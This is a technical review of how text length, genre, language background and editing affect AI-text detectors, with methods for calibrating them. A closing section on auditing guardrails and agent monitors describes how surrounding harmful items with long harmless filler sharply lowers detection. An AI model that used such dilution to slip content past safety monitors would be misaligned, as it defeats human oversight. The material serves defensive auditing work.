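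For the real log-likelihood detector, the formula gives about 1,100 tokens for 80% recall at a 5% false-positive rate. This figure is very uncertain. It is extrapolated from the averages and spreads measured at 200 tokens, the longest length Janga and Zhan tested, and those measured at 10 tokens would give about 6,000. The formula also assumes that the spread keeps shrinking with the square root of length, but in the real data it shrank more slowly. If the underlying differences between human texts persist at greater lengths, the detector may need more than 1,100 tokens or never reach 80% recall. But the gap between the human and machine averages widened with length, and further widening would lower the number of tokens needed.

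### Calibrating within length bins

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, introduced length bins together with conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from the ranks of scores on held-out human texts. The operator collects human texts of the kind the detector will see, scores them and sorts them into bins by length. The detector then compares a new text only with the m human texts in its own bin and computes

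p = (1 + the number of those texts with a score at least as high) / (m + 1).

The method flags a text if its p-value is at most α. With 199 human texts in the length bin and α at 5%, it flags a new text if at most nine of the human texts score as high or higher, because (1 + 9)/200 = 0.05.

The guarantee holds because a new human text from the same source as the 199 others is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top ten is 5%. Statisticians call such texts exchangeable, and break ties at random. The scores don't have to be normally distributed, which is useful for Binoculars. When Janga and Zhan set its thresholds from a fitted normal distribution, the false-positive rate was between 1.1% and 3.2% instead of 5%. With ranks, the average rate over 300 random divisions of the data was between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector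 and length.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but the rate for any one set can differ widely. In a simulation with a target of 1%, Janga and Zhan found that 95% of calibration sets with 100 texts gave a true rate between 0.02% and 3.71%. With 1,000 texts the range was 0.52% to 1.78%, and with 2,000 it was 0.64% to 1.37%. With fewer than 99 texts, no threshold can guarantee 1%, because even a text that outscores all of them has a p above 0.01. Hans and colleagues report recall at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and guaranteeing that rate in every bin would take at least 9,999 human texts in each.

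Narrow bins need a lot of data, but a wide bin can hide large errors at particular lengths. Zhu and colleagues use 100-token bins by default and found that widths up to 200 worked well, while 500 was clearly worse. Janga and Zhan pooled passages of 10 to 100 tokens into one bin. With a target false-positive rate of 5%, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of the 10-token human passages and 1.4% of the 100-token ones, while log-likelihood flagged 2.1% and 8.3%, respectively. The guarantee covers only the average over the whole bin, which was just under 5% for both detectors.

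A bin's relative width should matter more than its width in tokens. Under the drift formula, a text 10% shorter than the calibration length has a false-positive rate of 1.4% instead of 1%, whether the lengths are 9 and 10 tokens or 900 and 1,000. Bins whose upper limit is about 1.2 times their lower limit would keep the rate more even than 100-token bins, and would divide long texts into fewer bins. Comparing each text with the m human texts closest to it in length removes the bin edges, but Janga and Zhan point out that it loses the guarantee, because the choice of calibration texts then depends on the new text.

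Setting a separate threshold for each length bin can also raise recall. In Zhu and colleagues' data, longer texts had higher scores, so a single threshold was too strict for short machine-written texts. The table compares the recall of a single conformal threshold with that of per-bin thresholds, both at a 1% false-positive target. MAGE and RealDet are collections of human- and machine-written texts.

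| Detector and dataset | One threshold | Threshold per bin |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, MAGE | 50.2% | 75.8% |
| Binoculars, RealDet | 80.8% | 86.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, MAGE | 59.8% | 65.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, RealDet | 64.5% | 73.2% |

The large gain for Binoculars on MAGE may be partly due to chance in where the single threshold fell, since a 1% cutoff depends on a few extreme human texts. Zhu and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 texts per dataset. With about ten bins, each has around 500 texts on average, so the five or so highest-scoring texts determine each bin's threshold.

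The guarantee no longer holds when the human texts being scored are unlike those in the calibration set. Zhu and colleagues found higher false-positive rates when they calibrated Binoculars on a single kind of text, such as news or abstracts, and tested it on others. Even when a bin's overall false-positive rate is correct, the rates for different genres and writers within it can differ widely. Janga and Zhan made their short texts by cutting longer ones, but the first 50 tokens of an encyclopedia article are not much like a 50-token comment, so an operator who expects comments should calibrate on real ones.

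### When to withhold a verdict

Calibrating the threshold at each length holds the false-positive rate constant, even when a short text gives the detector almost no information. The table shows recall in Janga and Zhan's tests, with a separate threshold at each length set for a 5% false-positive rate.

| Tokens | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
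| 20 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 13.0% |
| 30 | 9.7% | 7.4% | 15.7% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% |

At 10 tokens, log-likelihood flagged a smaller share of machine passages than of human ones (4.8%). Binoculars had the highest recall, 59% at 200 tokens. Part of its rise from 29% at 100 tokens may come from the missing news articles, since it detected machine-written news much less often than machine-written reviews. Even with 59% recall, if one text in ten is machine-written and 5% of human texts are flagged, about 43% of the flagged texts are human.

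Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule for abstaining. For each bin, the operator measures recall on known machine-written texts and calculates a 95% confidence interval. If the top of the interval is below a chosen minimum, the detector returns "insufficient evidence at this length" for every text in the bin. The rule depends on a new text's length, not its score, so the false-positive guarantee still holds for texts that receive a verdict. With a minimum recall of 80%, all three detectors abstained at every length. With 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. With 30%, all three gave verdicts at 200 tokens.

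The rule is lenient because it uses the top of the interval. If a detector catches 8 of the 20 machine-written texts in a bin, its measured recall is 40%, but the interval extends to about 64%, so the bin passes a minimum of 50%. An operator with little data would therefore abstain less often than one with a lot. Using the bottom of the interval would have the opposite effect and seems safer when a flag can harm someone.

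Measured recall also depends on which models wrote the test passages. At 200 tokens, log-likelihood detected 61.1% of the passages by Llama 3.1 8B and 11.5% of those by Mistral 7B. If a length bin is judged by the average of the two, it can pass even though the detector misses most of Mistral's passages.

### Error rates on 50-word texts

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, compared detectors on full documents and on the same documents cut to 50 words. They set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary human documents. At 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's recall fell from 72% to 32%, while its false-positive rate stayed at 1%. This is expected of a standardized sum, because shortening the text leaves the center and spread of scores for human text roughly unchanged but moves scores for machine text toward them.

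Shortening a text evidently made RADAR, a classifier trained on human and machine-written text, more likely to classify it as machine-written, whoever wrote it. RADAR's recall rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts.

Binoculars remained stable in the same test, which seems to conflict with Janga and Zhan's results. One possible reason is that Shill and Nandi set its threshold on documents of mixed length, some as short as 30 words, so the threshold already allowed for some of the scatter among short texts. Their truncated set was also small. If they sampled both classes equally, it had about 290 human documents, so a 1% rate is about three documents.

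Results from Kazakh fall in between. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested detectors on 1,530 human passages written before ChatGPT's release and on machine-written text from several models. At thresholds set for 1% false positives on longer passages, Binoculars flagged 3.0% to 4.8% of 50-word human excerpts, depending on which pair of language models computed the score. Fast-DetectGPT flagged between 0.3% and 1.0% with three of the five scoring models, but 2.8% and 3.6% with the other two. The drift formula correctly predicts an increase for Binoculars, but a larger one for such a large cut in length. Variation between writers and subjects, which does not shrink in longer texts, would produce that difference.

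Shortening a text can raise or lower a trained classifier's false positive rate. On the same Kazakh texts, the public detector Fakespot flagged 25.5% of full human-written passages and 87.6% of 50-word excerpts, while another detector, TMR, flagged 81.4% of the full passages and 14.2% of the excerpts. Both were trained on English text and are unusable for Kazakh at any length, but their opposite results show that the direction of the length effect has to be measured.

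### Matching lengths in training

Ozaman also trained a detector for Kazakh by fine-tuning mDeBERTa, a multilingual language model. It separated full passages almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but at its default threshold it flagged 24.4% of 50-word human excerpts, compared with 7.6% of full human passages. The detector had probably learned to associate short texts with machines, because about 18.5% of the machine texts in its training data had fewer than 120 words, compared with only 0.5% of the human ones. When Ozaman added text from two Kazakh-built models to the training data, one of which wrote especially short answers, the share of 50-word human excerpts that the detector flagged rose to 82.2%.

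Ozaman tried two remedies. The first, length-matched training, shortened half of the human training passages to lengths typical of the machine texts, and 15% of both classes to between 40 and 120 words. The second set separate length-specific thresholds for texts of 50 to 99 words, 100 to 109 words, and longer. The table shows the effect of adding each change to those above it. Recall is for models whose text was in the training data.

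| Version | Human passages flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | Machine passages caught | 50-word machine excerpts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Threshold set for 1% false positives on full passages | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 67.5% |
| Training on altered scripts | 0.8% | 5.6% | 99.7% | 95.7% |
| Length-matched training | 1.9% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 94.2% |
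| Length-specific thresholds | 1.9% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 67.3% |

Training on altered scripts prepares the detector for Kazakh in the Latin alphabet and for Latin letters mixed into Cyrillic text. It also made the detector flag more short human texts, but the length corrections mostly reversed this increase. On 50-word excerpts, the final version does no better than the simple recalibrated version in the second row. The thresholds reduced false positives from 3.6% to 1.3% but also lowered recall by 27 points.

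Length-matched training probably adds little once the thresholds depend on length. On the 50-word excerpts, adding it to length-specific thresholds lowered the false-positive rate from 1.5% to 1.3%, a difference of about one of the 394 human excerpts, but it also lowered recall from 79.4% to 67.3%. Length-matched training is more useful to an institution that keeps the default threshold. At that threshold, it reduced the share of short human excerpts flagged from 26.9% to 13.2%.

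Length-specific thresholds also reduced recall on naturally short machine texts. For Sherkala, a Kazakh-built model that often writes fewer than 120 words, recall fell from 69.3% to 61.3%. The width of the shortest length bin probably contributed, because Ozaman fitted that bin's threshold on passages cut to exactly 50 words but applied it to texts of up to 99 words. A lower threshold would probably have been enough for those longer texts.

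All of these thresholds are based on only 391 human passages, so about four passages determine a 1% cutoff. Ozaman calculates that a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on a sample of that size has an actual rate between 0.4% and 2.6% in 95% of cases. The rise in the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 1.9% on full passages after length-matched training could therefore be due to chance. On the development data, the rate rose only from 1.3% to 1.5%.

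## Testing AI-text detectors for effects of genre, language and editing

Genre, the writer's command of the language, and editing can all change a detector's score, even between texts of equal length. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) used Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, to measure the average negative log-probability per token of Czech texts. They cut the texts to at most 512 tokens and skipped the first 50, where the model has little context. Human texts from a corpus of mostly newspapers and magazines averaged 3.30, and GPT-4o's imitations averaged 2.14. Human-written Wikipedia articles of the same length averaged 2.40.

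If the scores follow normal distributions, a threshold of 2.74 misclassifies about 2% of both human and machine texts in the first corpus. The same threshold labels about 87% of the human Wikipedia articles machine-written. The score is still useful within Wikipedia, where GPT-4o's articles averaged 1.67 and a threshold of 1.96 would misclassify about 7% of both human and machine articles. The problem also occurs in English. At 50 tokens, a single log-likelihood threshold in Janga and Zhan's tests flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia passages but 0.8% of news passages.

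### Why some human writing is predictable

Perplexity shows only how predictable a text is, but evidence of machine authorship is a ratio:

p(text | machine) / p(text | human).

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) argues that a perplexity score approximates the numerator and omits the denominator. A stock phrase therefore lowers perplexity even though it is weak evidence of machine authorship, since humans and machines are both likely to write it.

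Formulaic genres contain many stock phrases, which lower perplexity. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, cites a finding by Dalalah and Dalalah that literature-review sections are particularly prone to false positives. A limited vocabulary also lowers perplexity, because common words tend to be more probable than rare ones. Wide copying has the same effect, since a model that saw many copies of a passage in training can predict it almost word for word. Al Ali and colleagues suspect that training data partly explains their low values for Wikipedia.

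Correcting grammar removes improbable tokens. When Smirnov corrected the grammar of non-native writers' essays with little change in content or length, the estimated probability of AI authorship rose by 0.15 to 0.21. That was about three times the rise for fluent native writing. Editing already clean New York Times articles had almost no effect.

Some scores avoid much of this bias. Smirnov measured how often a formal human text scored as more machine-like than an informal one. This AUROC was 0.907 for log-rank and 0.675 for a plain likelihood score, but 0.454 for Binoculars and 0.328 for Fast-DetectGPT. The last two compare a text's probability with its expected value under the models, which partly restores the missing denominator. However, Fast-DetectGPT showed the opposite bias, usually scoring informal human texts as more machine-like than formal ones.

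### Non-native writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence of bias. It tested seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.2% of the American essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had lower perplexity than the rest.

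The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false-positive rate fell to 11.8%. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays raised their rate to 56.7%. This is good evidence that vocabulary matters, although ChatGPT may also have changed other things. The original comparison is weaker evidence because the two groups of writers also differed in age and assignment. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2.

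Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It falsely flagged 21 of the TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. That is a large improvement, but a gap remains. Plagramme's scores were almost uncorrelated with perplexity, so something else probably caused the remaining gap.

Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers in Czech. They paired each of 450 essays by non-native writers with the native student's essay closest in file size. The non-native essays were less predictable, averaging 3.48 compared with 3.19 for the native ones. They attribute this to two opposing effects, since a limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable and grammatical errors make it less so. Czech has many word endings to get wrong, so errors may matter more than in English. The two effects would also explain why ChatGPT's richer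 vocabulary lowered AI scores in one experiment while Smirnov's grammar corrections raised them in another.

Plagramme flagged two of 100 non-native Czech essays and one of 100 native ones. Genre had a much larger effect on a simple word-frequency detector that the researchers trained. It flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones, but 80.2% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT.

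### Editing by people and by AI

Comparing a document before and after editing removes the differences between writers. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs from a commercial editing service. Each pair was a non-native English writer's original and a native speaker's edited version. The median length changed by only 6.5 words, so length can hardly explain the results. The table shows false-positive rates for selected detectors on the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022. MAGE here is a classifier, not the dataset of the same name.

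| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Park and colleagues' main finding is that false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%, but much of this range comes from the thresholds. They converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For log-likelihood, this puts the threshold at −5 per token. Janga and Zhan's 200-token human passages averaged −3.46, so that threshold would flag practically all of them.

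The near-zero rate for Binoculars is also doubtful. The published conversion formula gives higher AI scores to higher ratios, but in the original method a low ratio indicates machine writing. Unless Park and colleagues inverted the ratio first, they applied the detector backwards. The average converted score of 0.384 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.905, a typical value for human text, which suggests they did not invert it.

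Changes in the scores are better evidence than the absolute rates, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The same editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's average AI score and lowered MAGE's. MAGE's score fell by 0.032 in the least-edited fifth of documents and by 0.214 in the most-edited fifth. However, the amount of editing explained at most 4.1% of the variation in any detector's score changes. The study included no edited machine text, so it cannot show whether editing makes human and machine writing harder to tell apart.

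An institution also has to decide how much AI editing is acceptable. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) started with 916 student essays from before ChatGPT and had language models produce more than 12,500 others. They defined eight levels of student contribution, from unaided writing through light correction and full rewriting to AI-generated essays that another model had disguised. The table shows recall on unacceptable texts when the threshold flags 5% of acceptable ones.

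| Detector | Only unaided writing acceptable | AI correction and rewriting also acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 61.5% | 32.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 73.5% | 55.4% |
| Ghostbuster | 57.4% | 22.3% |
| RoBERTa | 90.6% | 38.8% |

If AI has rewritten a student's essay, a flag correctly indicates AI involvement, but it is still a false accusation under the second policy. Avoiding such accusations requires a higher threshold, which lowers recall.

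Recall also varied with the source of the essays, although most were about 300 words long. Under the second policy, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 67.2% of unacceptable texts based on British university assignments but 30.5% of those based on American school essays.

### Formatting and traces of data collection

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of a text and examined their errors with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features. One classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.80, but according to its error counts it flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) as AI-generated.

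The most influential feature was the number of paragraphs. The median was 1 for both the machine texts that the classifier caught and the human texts that it wrongly flagged, but 17 for the human texts that it passed. Length may be part of the reason, since the wrongly flagged human texts averaged 221 words and the other human texts 421. SHAP shows which features a classifier used, but separating the effect of paragraphs from that of length would require comparing texts of equal length.

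A formatting difference can also look like bias against a group of writers. Al Ali and colleagues trained a neural detector that flagged 47.6% of non-native Czech essays and 28.4% of native ones. The native essays contained non-breaking spaces, which prevent line breaks. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the rate for native essays rose to 57.6%, higher than for non-native ones.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) studied 1,882 Russian documents. A baseline given only each text's source had a median AUROC of 1.0, so a detector could do perfectly on such data by recognizing where texts came from. Kirichenko also had the same models write on the same tasks under differently worded instructions. After the change, three scoring methods gave lower machine scores while a language model judge gave higher ones, so even the direction of an effect may differ between detectors.

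### Comparing false-positive rates by group

An operator can first list the variables that might affect the score, such as genre, assignment, language background, editing, formatting and source. The operator can then collect texts known to be human-written for each group and compare false-positive rates at one fixed threshold. Using a separate threshold for each group at this stage would hide differences between the groups.

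Groups of texts should have the same length distribution before their detector results are compared. Smirnov found that one detector, at its default threshold, flagged 33.5% of New York Times articles and 70% of formal student essays. Length explained part of the result for the articles, but the result for the essays persisted after controlling for length.

Calibrating on a mixed sample, including by conformal methods, controls only the average false-positive rate. If 80% of the human texts are news with a rate of 2% and 20% are encyclopedia articles with a rate of 17%, the average is exactly 5%, but someone who writes only encyclopedia articles faces a rate of 17%. In general, a group that makes up a share w of the sample can have a rate as high as α/w, where α is the target. With a target of 5%, a detector could flag every text from a group that supplies 5% of the sample.

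Separate thresholds solve this only if each group has enough texts. Four genres, two language backgrounds, two levels of editing and six length bins make 96 groups. Setting a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate takes at least 99 human texts per group, or 9,504 in total. With 1,000 per group, the total is 96,000. Checking the false-positive rate in each group also takes many texts. Plagramme flagged none of 29 essays by advanced non-native writers of Czech, but with 95% confidence this shows only that the true rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 texts with no false positives.

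In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four detectors on more than 200,000 samples covering categories such as dialect, age and formality. The main disparity was low recall for underrepresented groups, which checking only false positives would miss. If a group has enough data, the operator can set a separate threshold for it and measure recall again. The detector should abstain for groups that lack data.

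A university knows which assignment a text is for, but often doesn't know the student's first language or whether an editor helped. If it cannot tell apart groups that differ in these ways, it can apply the strictest of their thresholds to everyone. This keeps each group's false-positive rate at or below the target but lowers recall.

### Can better engineering prevent false accusations?

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that no detector working from a single text can avoid false accusations if some students write much like AI. The argument uses total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in how often any rule could flag two kinds of text. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector with recall β therefore has a false-positive rate for a group of at least

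β − TV,

where TV is the distance between that group's writing and the AI's.

Suppose 10% of students write at a distance of 0.05 from AI text. A detector with 80% recall must flag at least 75% of their work, which alone makes the overall false-positive rate at least 7.5%. If the university limits the false-positive rate to 1% for every student, recall cannot exceed 6%.

The inequality is correct, but these distances are assumptions. Garland cites estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 for the distance between human and AI writing overall, based on 300-token passages and GPT-3 models, and considers values below 0.1 plausible for some students. But Garland's appendix notes that the distance for pooled writing cannot exceed the average distance for individual writers, so students must on average be at least as far from AI text as the pooled estimate. The number of students who are much closer cannot be inferred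 from that estimate. The distance also grows with text length, which lowers the minimum false-positive rate.

A good detector could disprove the pessimistic assumptions, because the total variation (TV) distance must be at least recall minus the false-positive rate. If a detector caught 90% of machine texts and flagged 1% of a group's own writing, the distance for that group would be at least 0.89. Kirichenko cites Jabarian and Imas's (2025) audit of four detectors, in which one commercial system could detect machine text with false positives capped at 0.5%, while open systems misclassified up to 78% of human texts. A detector with a low overall false-positive rate could still have a high rate for a small group.

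Smirnov found that the predictability signal that helped detectors recognize text from unfamiliar AI models also made them flag formal human writing. To catch 90% of text from unfamiliar models, one detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other collections, compared with 13% in the same domain. None of the training methods, thresholds or ensembles that Smirnov tested removed this bias without weakening detection of new models. Other methods might, and the 13% figure suggests that local calibration would help considerably.

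Garland instead recommends using other evidence, such as drafts, oral examinations or comparisons with the student's earlier work. The bounds apply only to decisions based on a single text.

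## Auditing a safety monitor by adding harmless text

Existing texts that differ in length usually differ in other ways too, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length. An operator can instead add harmless text to the same inputs and check whether the verdicts change. This test is especially useful for guardrails that are language models. They read the whole input and write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", so there is no explicit aggregation rule from which to calculate the effect of length.

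### Building a paired test

The audit starts with a fixed set of short labeled items, some harmful and some safe. The operator records the monitor's verdict on each item alone, then embeds the item in harmless filler text and records the verdict for each combination of total length, item position and filler type. The monitor should run as it does in operation, including any thresholds that vary with length.

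Because every item appears with and without filler, the operator can count how many verdicts changed. If the monitor catches a harmful items alone but misses them in filler, and catches b others only in filler, then recall over N harmful items changes by (b − a)/N. The standard error of this change is

√(a + b − (a − b)²/N) / N.

Suppose a monitor catches 170 of 200 harmful items when each is shown alone, but only 130 when the same items are surrounded by harmless filler. It misses 45 items it had caught before and catches 5 it had missed. Recall has fallen by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Testing the filler condition on 200 different items would give a standard error of 4.2 points for the same drop.

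The compute needed for a full grid grows quickly. Eight lengths, five positions and two kinds of filler make 80 combinations, or 32,000 verdicts for 400 items. If the lengths double from 256 to 32,768 words, the monitor processes about 260 million words. Giving each item one random position at each length cuts this to a fifth but makes the results for each position less precise.

The audit needs safe items because a monitor that flagged every long input would have perfect recall at long lengths. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened records of AI agents working on a bank-transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless records higher average suspicion scores than malicious ones.

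A related problem arises when a language model reviews an AI agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of increasing the number of actions per review from one to eight. In a simulated retail task, the share of faulty plans that Llama 3.3 70B rejected rose from 76.5% to 97.0%, but the number of correct plans it rejected also rose, from 13 to 29 of 31. The main cause was that in longer reviews the model judged more actions without seeing their results. Adding meaningless text hardly changed how many correct plans it rejected.

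### LongGuard's test of 15 guardrails

The largest audit of this kind is *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026). They embedded harmful and safe prompts and responses from 17 safety benchmarks in passages from English Wikipedia. The inputs had eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words, with the item at one of five positions. Each item appeared once with random passages and once with passages on a similar topic. This gave 17,600 unsafe and 12,800 safe inputs.

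The results at each length come from a separate sample of items from the same benchmarks. An operator who reuses the same items at every length can measure the effect of length more precisely.

The 15 guardrails were 13 models, two of which the researchers tested at both a strict and a loose setting. Average recall across all 15 fell from 73.1% at 256 words to 23.0% at 32,768. Without the two loose versions, it fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. The table shows some of the individual results. Unreadable outputs are those the software could not extract a verdict from.

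| Guardrail | Unsafe caught, 256 words | Unsafe caught, 32,768 words | Safe flagged, 256 words | Safe flagged, 32,768 words | Unreadable, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| NemotronGuard V3 8B | 78.1% | 16.9% | 13.7% | 45.9% | 36.0% |
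| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% | 39.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 32,768 words, ShieldGemma flagged nothing at all. An audit with only safe items would have given it a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues write that recall fell steadily with length, but three of the 15 guardrails recovered slightly at the longest inputs. They also report that the share of safe items judged correctly fell by an average of 1.30 points, but their figures for the individual guardrails average to an increase of 1.30 points. Eleven of the 15 flagged fewer safe items at 32,768 words than at 256, so the typical guardrail became more likely to call a long input safe, whether or not it was.

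A lower threshold for long inputs might recover some of the lost recall. The operator can't tell how much from verdicts alone, because they don't include how close each input's score was to the threshold. If the monitor provides scores, the operator should also calculate the AUROC at each length.

The averages do not reliably show how any one monitor performs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports a similar split among monitors that read agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Average performance declined smoothly with length, but two of the seven monitors went from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones. Results on short sessions did not predict which monitors would fail.

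### Dilution and length

Adding filler makes an input longer and also reduces the share of it that is harmful. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of inputs by repeating each unsafe item until it filled the target length, which keeps the harmful share at nearly 100% at every length. Average recall on these inputs fell 17.9 points, from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with 50.9 points in the main test. The difference of 33 points, about two-thirds of the drop in the main test, is an estimate of the effect of diluting the harmful content.

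At 256 words, recall was 9.4 points lower with filler than with repetition, so even the shortest inputs in the main test were somewhat diluted. This is a good reason to begin an audit by testing each item alone.

Repetition is an imperfect control. A 100-word item appears more than 300 times in a 32,768-word input, and the extra copies may make it easier to detect, which would hide some of the effect of length. Such repetitive text is also unusual and could cause errors of its own. Still, the gap is large enough that dilution was very likely the main cause.

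Another method is to hide the filler from the model while keeping the remaining text in its original position. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) used this method on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell as inputs grew longer, even though the models could attend only to the relevant text. This suggests that length itself harms performance.

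*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found that hiding filler text from a model can reduce accuracy more than leaving it visible. The task was to find a four-digit code in a long text. Hiding the filler in a 32,000-token input reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small language model, by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not reduce it. Hidden text leaves long gaps in the position numbering, and the model never encountered such gaps in training.

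Blank space is also a poor filler. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, about 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Liu therefore recommends visible neutral text as the control for length. These experiments used small general-purpose models, so they support the choice of control but do not show how much length affects a guardrail.

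### Unreadable verdicts

If software could not read the verdict in a guardrail's output, Chen and colleagues counted the output as wrong, which made it a miss on an unsafe item and a false alarm on a safe one. For NemotronGuard V3, 36.0% of the outputs were unreadable at 32,768 words. If these failures were equally common for safe and unsafe items, then among items with readable verdicts, the model flagged about 15% of the safe ones, close to its rate at 256 words, and only about 26% of the unsafe ones. The scoring rule therefore explains most of the apparent rise in false alarms, but recall did fall.

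Unreadable verdicts cause only false alarms if the software blocks those inputs, and only misses if it lets them through. An audit should separately count flagged inputs, passed inputs and inputs with unreadable verdicts, then calculate error rates under the rule the operator actually uses.

Closed models can also fail. OpenAI advises developers who use its moderation models to check the result type before reading the scores, because a moderation step that cannot finish may return an error instead of scores.

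### How dilution affects the model's attention

A language model's attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to its next calculation. As in an attention probe, they add up to 1, so a harmful passage can lose weight as the text grows. Chen and colleagues measured these weights in six guardrails when each model produced its verdict. As the inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the weight on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The inputs had become 128 times as long, so attention was still concentrated on the passage to some extent.

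The difference between all six guardrails' scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank, and for several it often became negative. Neither the attention nor the score difference fell as much when the unsafe item filled the whole input.

Across the six models and eight lengths, the partial correlation controlling for length was 0.65 between attention and score difference, and 0.83 between score difference and recall. The researchers note that other variables could still explain these correlations.

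They therefore changed the attention directly. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, hiding all the filler raised average recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they hid the unsafe item and left an equal amount of filler visible, the guardrails still flagged 24.0% of the inputs. That rate is high for text that had passed a screening by guardrails, so hiding text may have affected the verdicts here too.

A less invasive experiment left all the text in place. Some attention heads, the parallel units that calculate attention, focus on the unsafe passage much more than other heads do. Recall rose by 6.4 points when the most selective 5% of heads had their attention to that passage multiplied by eight. The same change in randomly chosen heads had practically no effect. This is good evidence that attention to the passage affects recall, although the gain is small compared with the loss from dilution.

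### Choosing items, filler and positions

In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia filler with real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia articles. Between 256 and 32,768 words, the average recall of six guardrails fell from 68.7% to 27.3% with conversations, from 83.7% to 49.0% with code and from 71.7% to 38.7% with Chinese articles. Each figure is based on about 50 unsafe items, so small differences between fillers may be due to chance, but the fall is clear with all three.

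Filler on the same topic as the item can help or hurt. In Liu's retrieval task, accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21% when the filler contained statements in the same format as the answer, some with conflicting codes. In LongGuard, average recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with related passages than with random ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a related topic keeps the guardrail sensitive to risk. But this comparison covers only unsafe items, so it can't rule out that related text makes a guardrail flag more safe items as well. An operator should test both kinds of filler with safe items too.

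Chen and colleagues screened their filler by discarding any Wikipedia passage that any of a group of guardrails flagged. This keeps accidental harmful content out of the test, but it also removes the harmless passages most likely to cause false alarms. Real traffic contains such passages, so the operator should add a second set of filler from ordinary traffic and have people, rather than guardrails, check that it is harmless.

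An item's position has a large effect on recall at some lengths. For prompts in LongGuard, the gap in recall between items at either end and items further inside was 6.7 points at 256 words and 30.9 points at 16,384 words. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) reports a different pattern, in which models usually detected harmful sentences best at the beginning and worst at the end. An audit that always puts the item in the same place could easily miss a monitor's weakest position.

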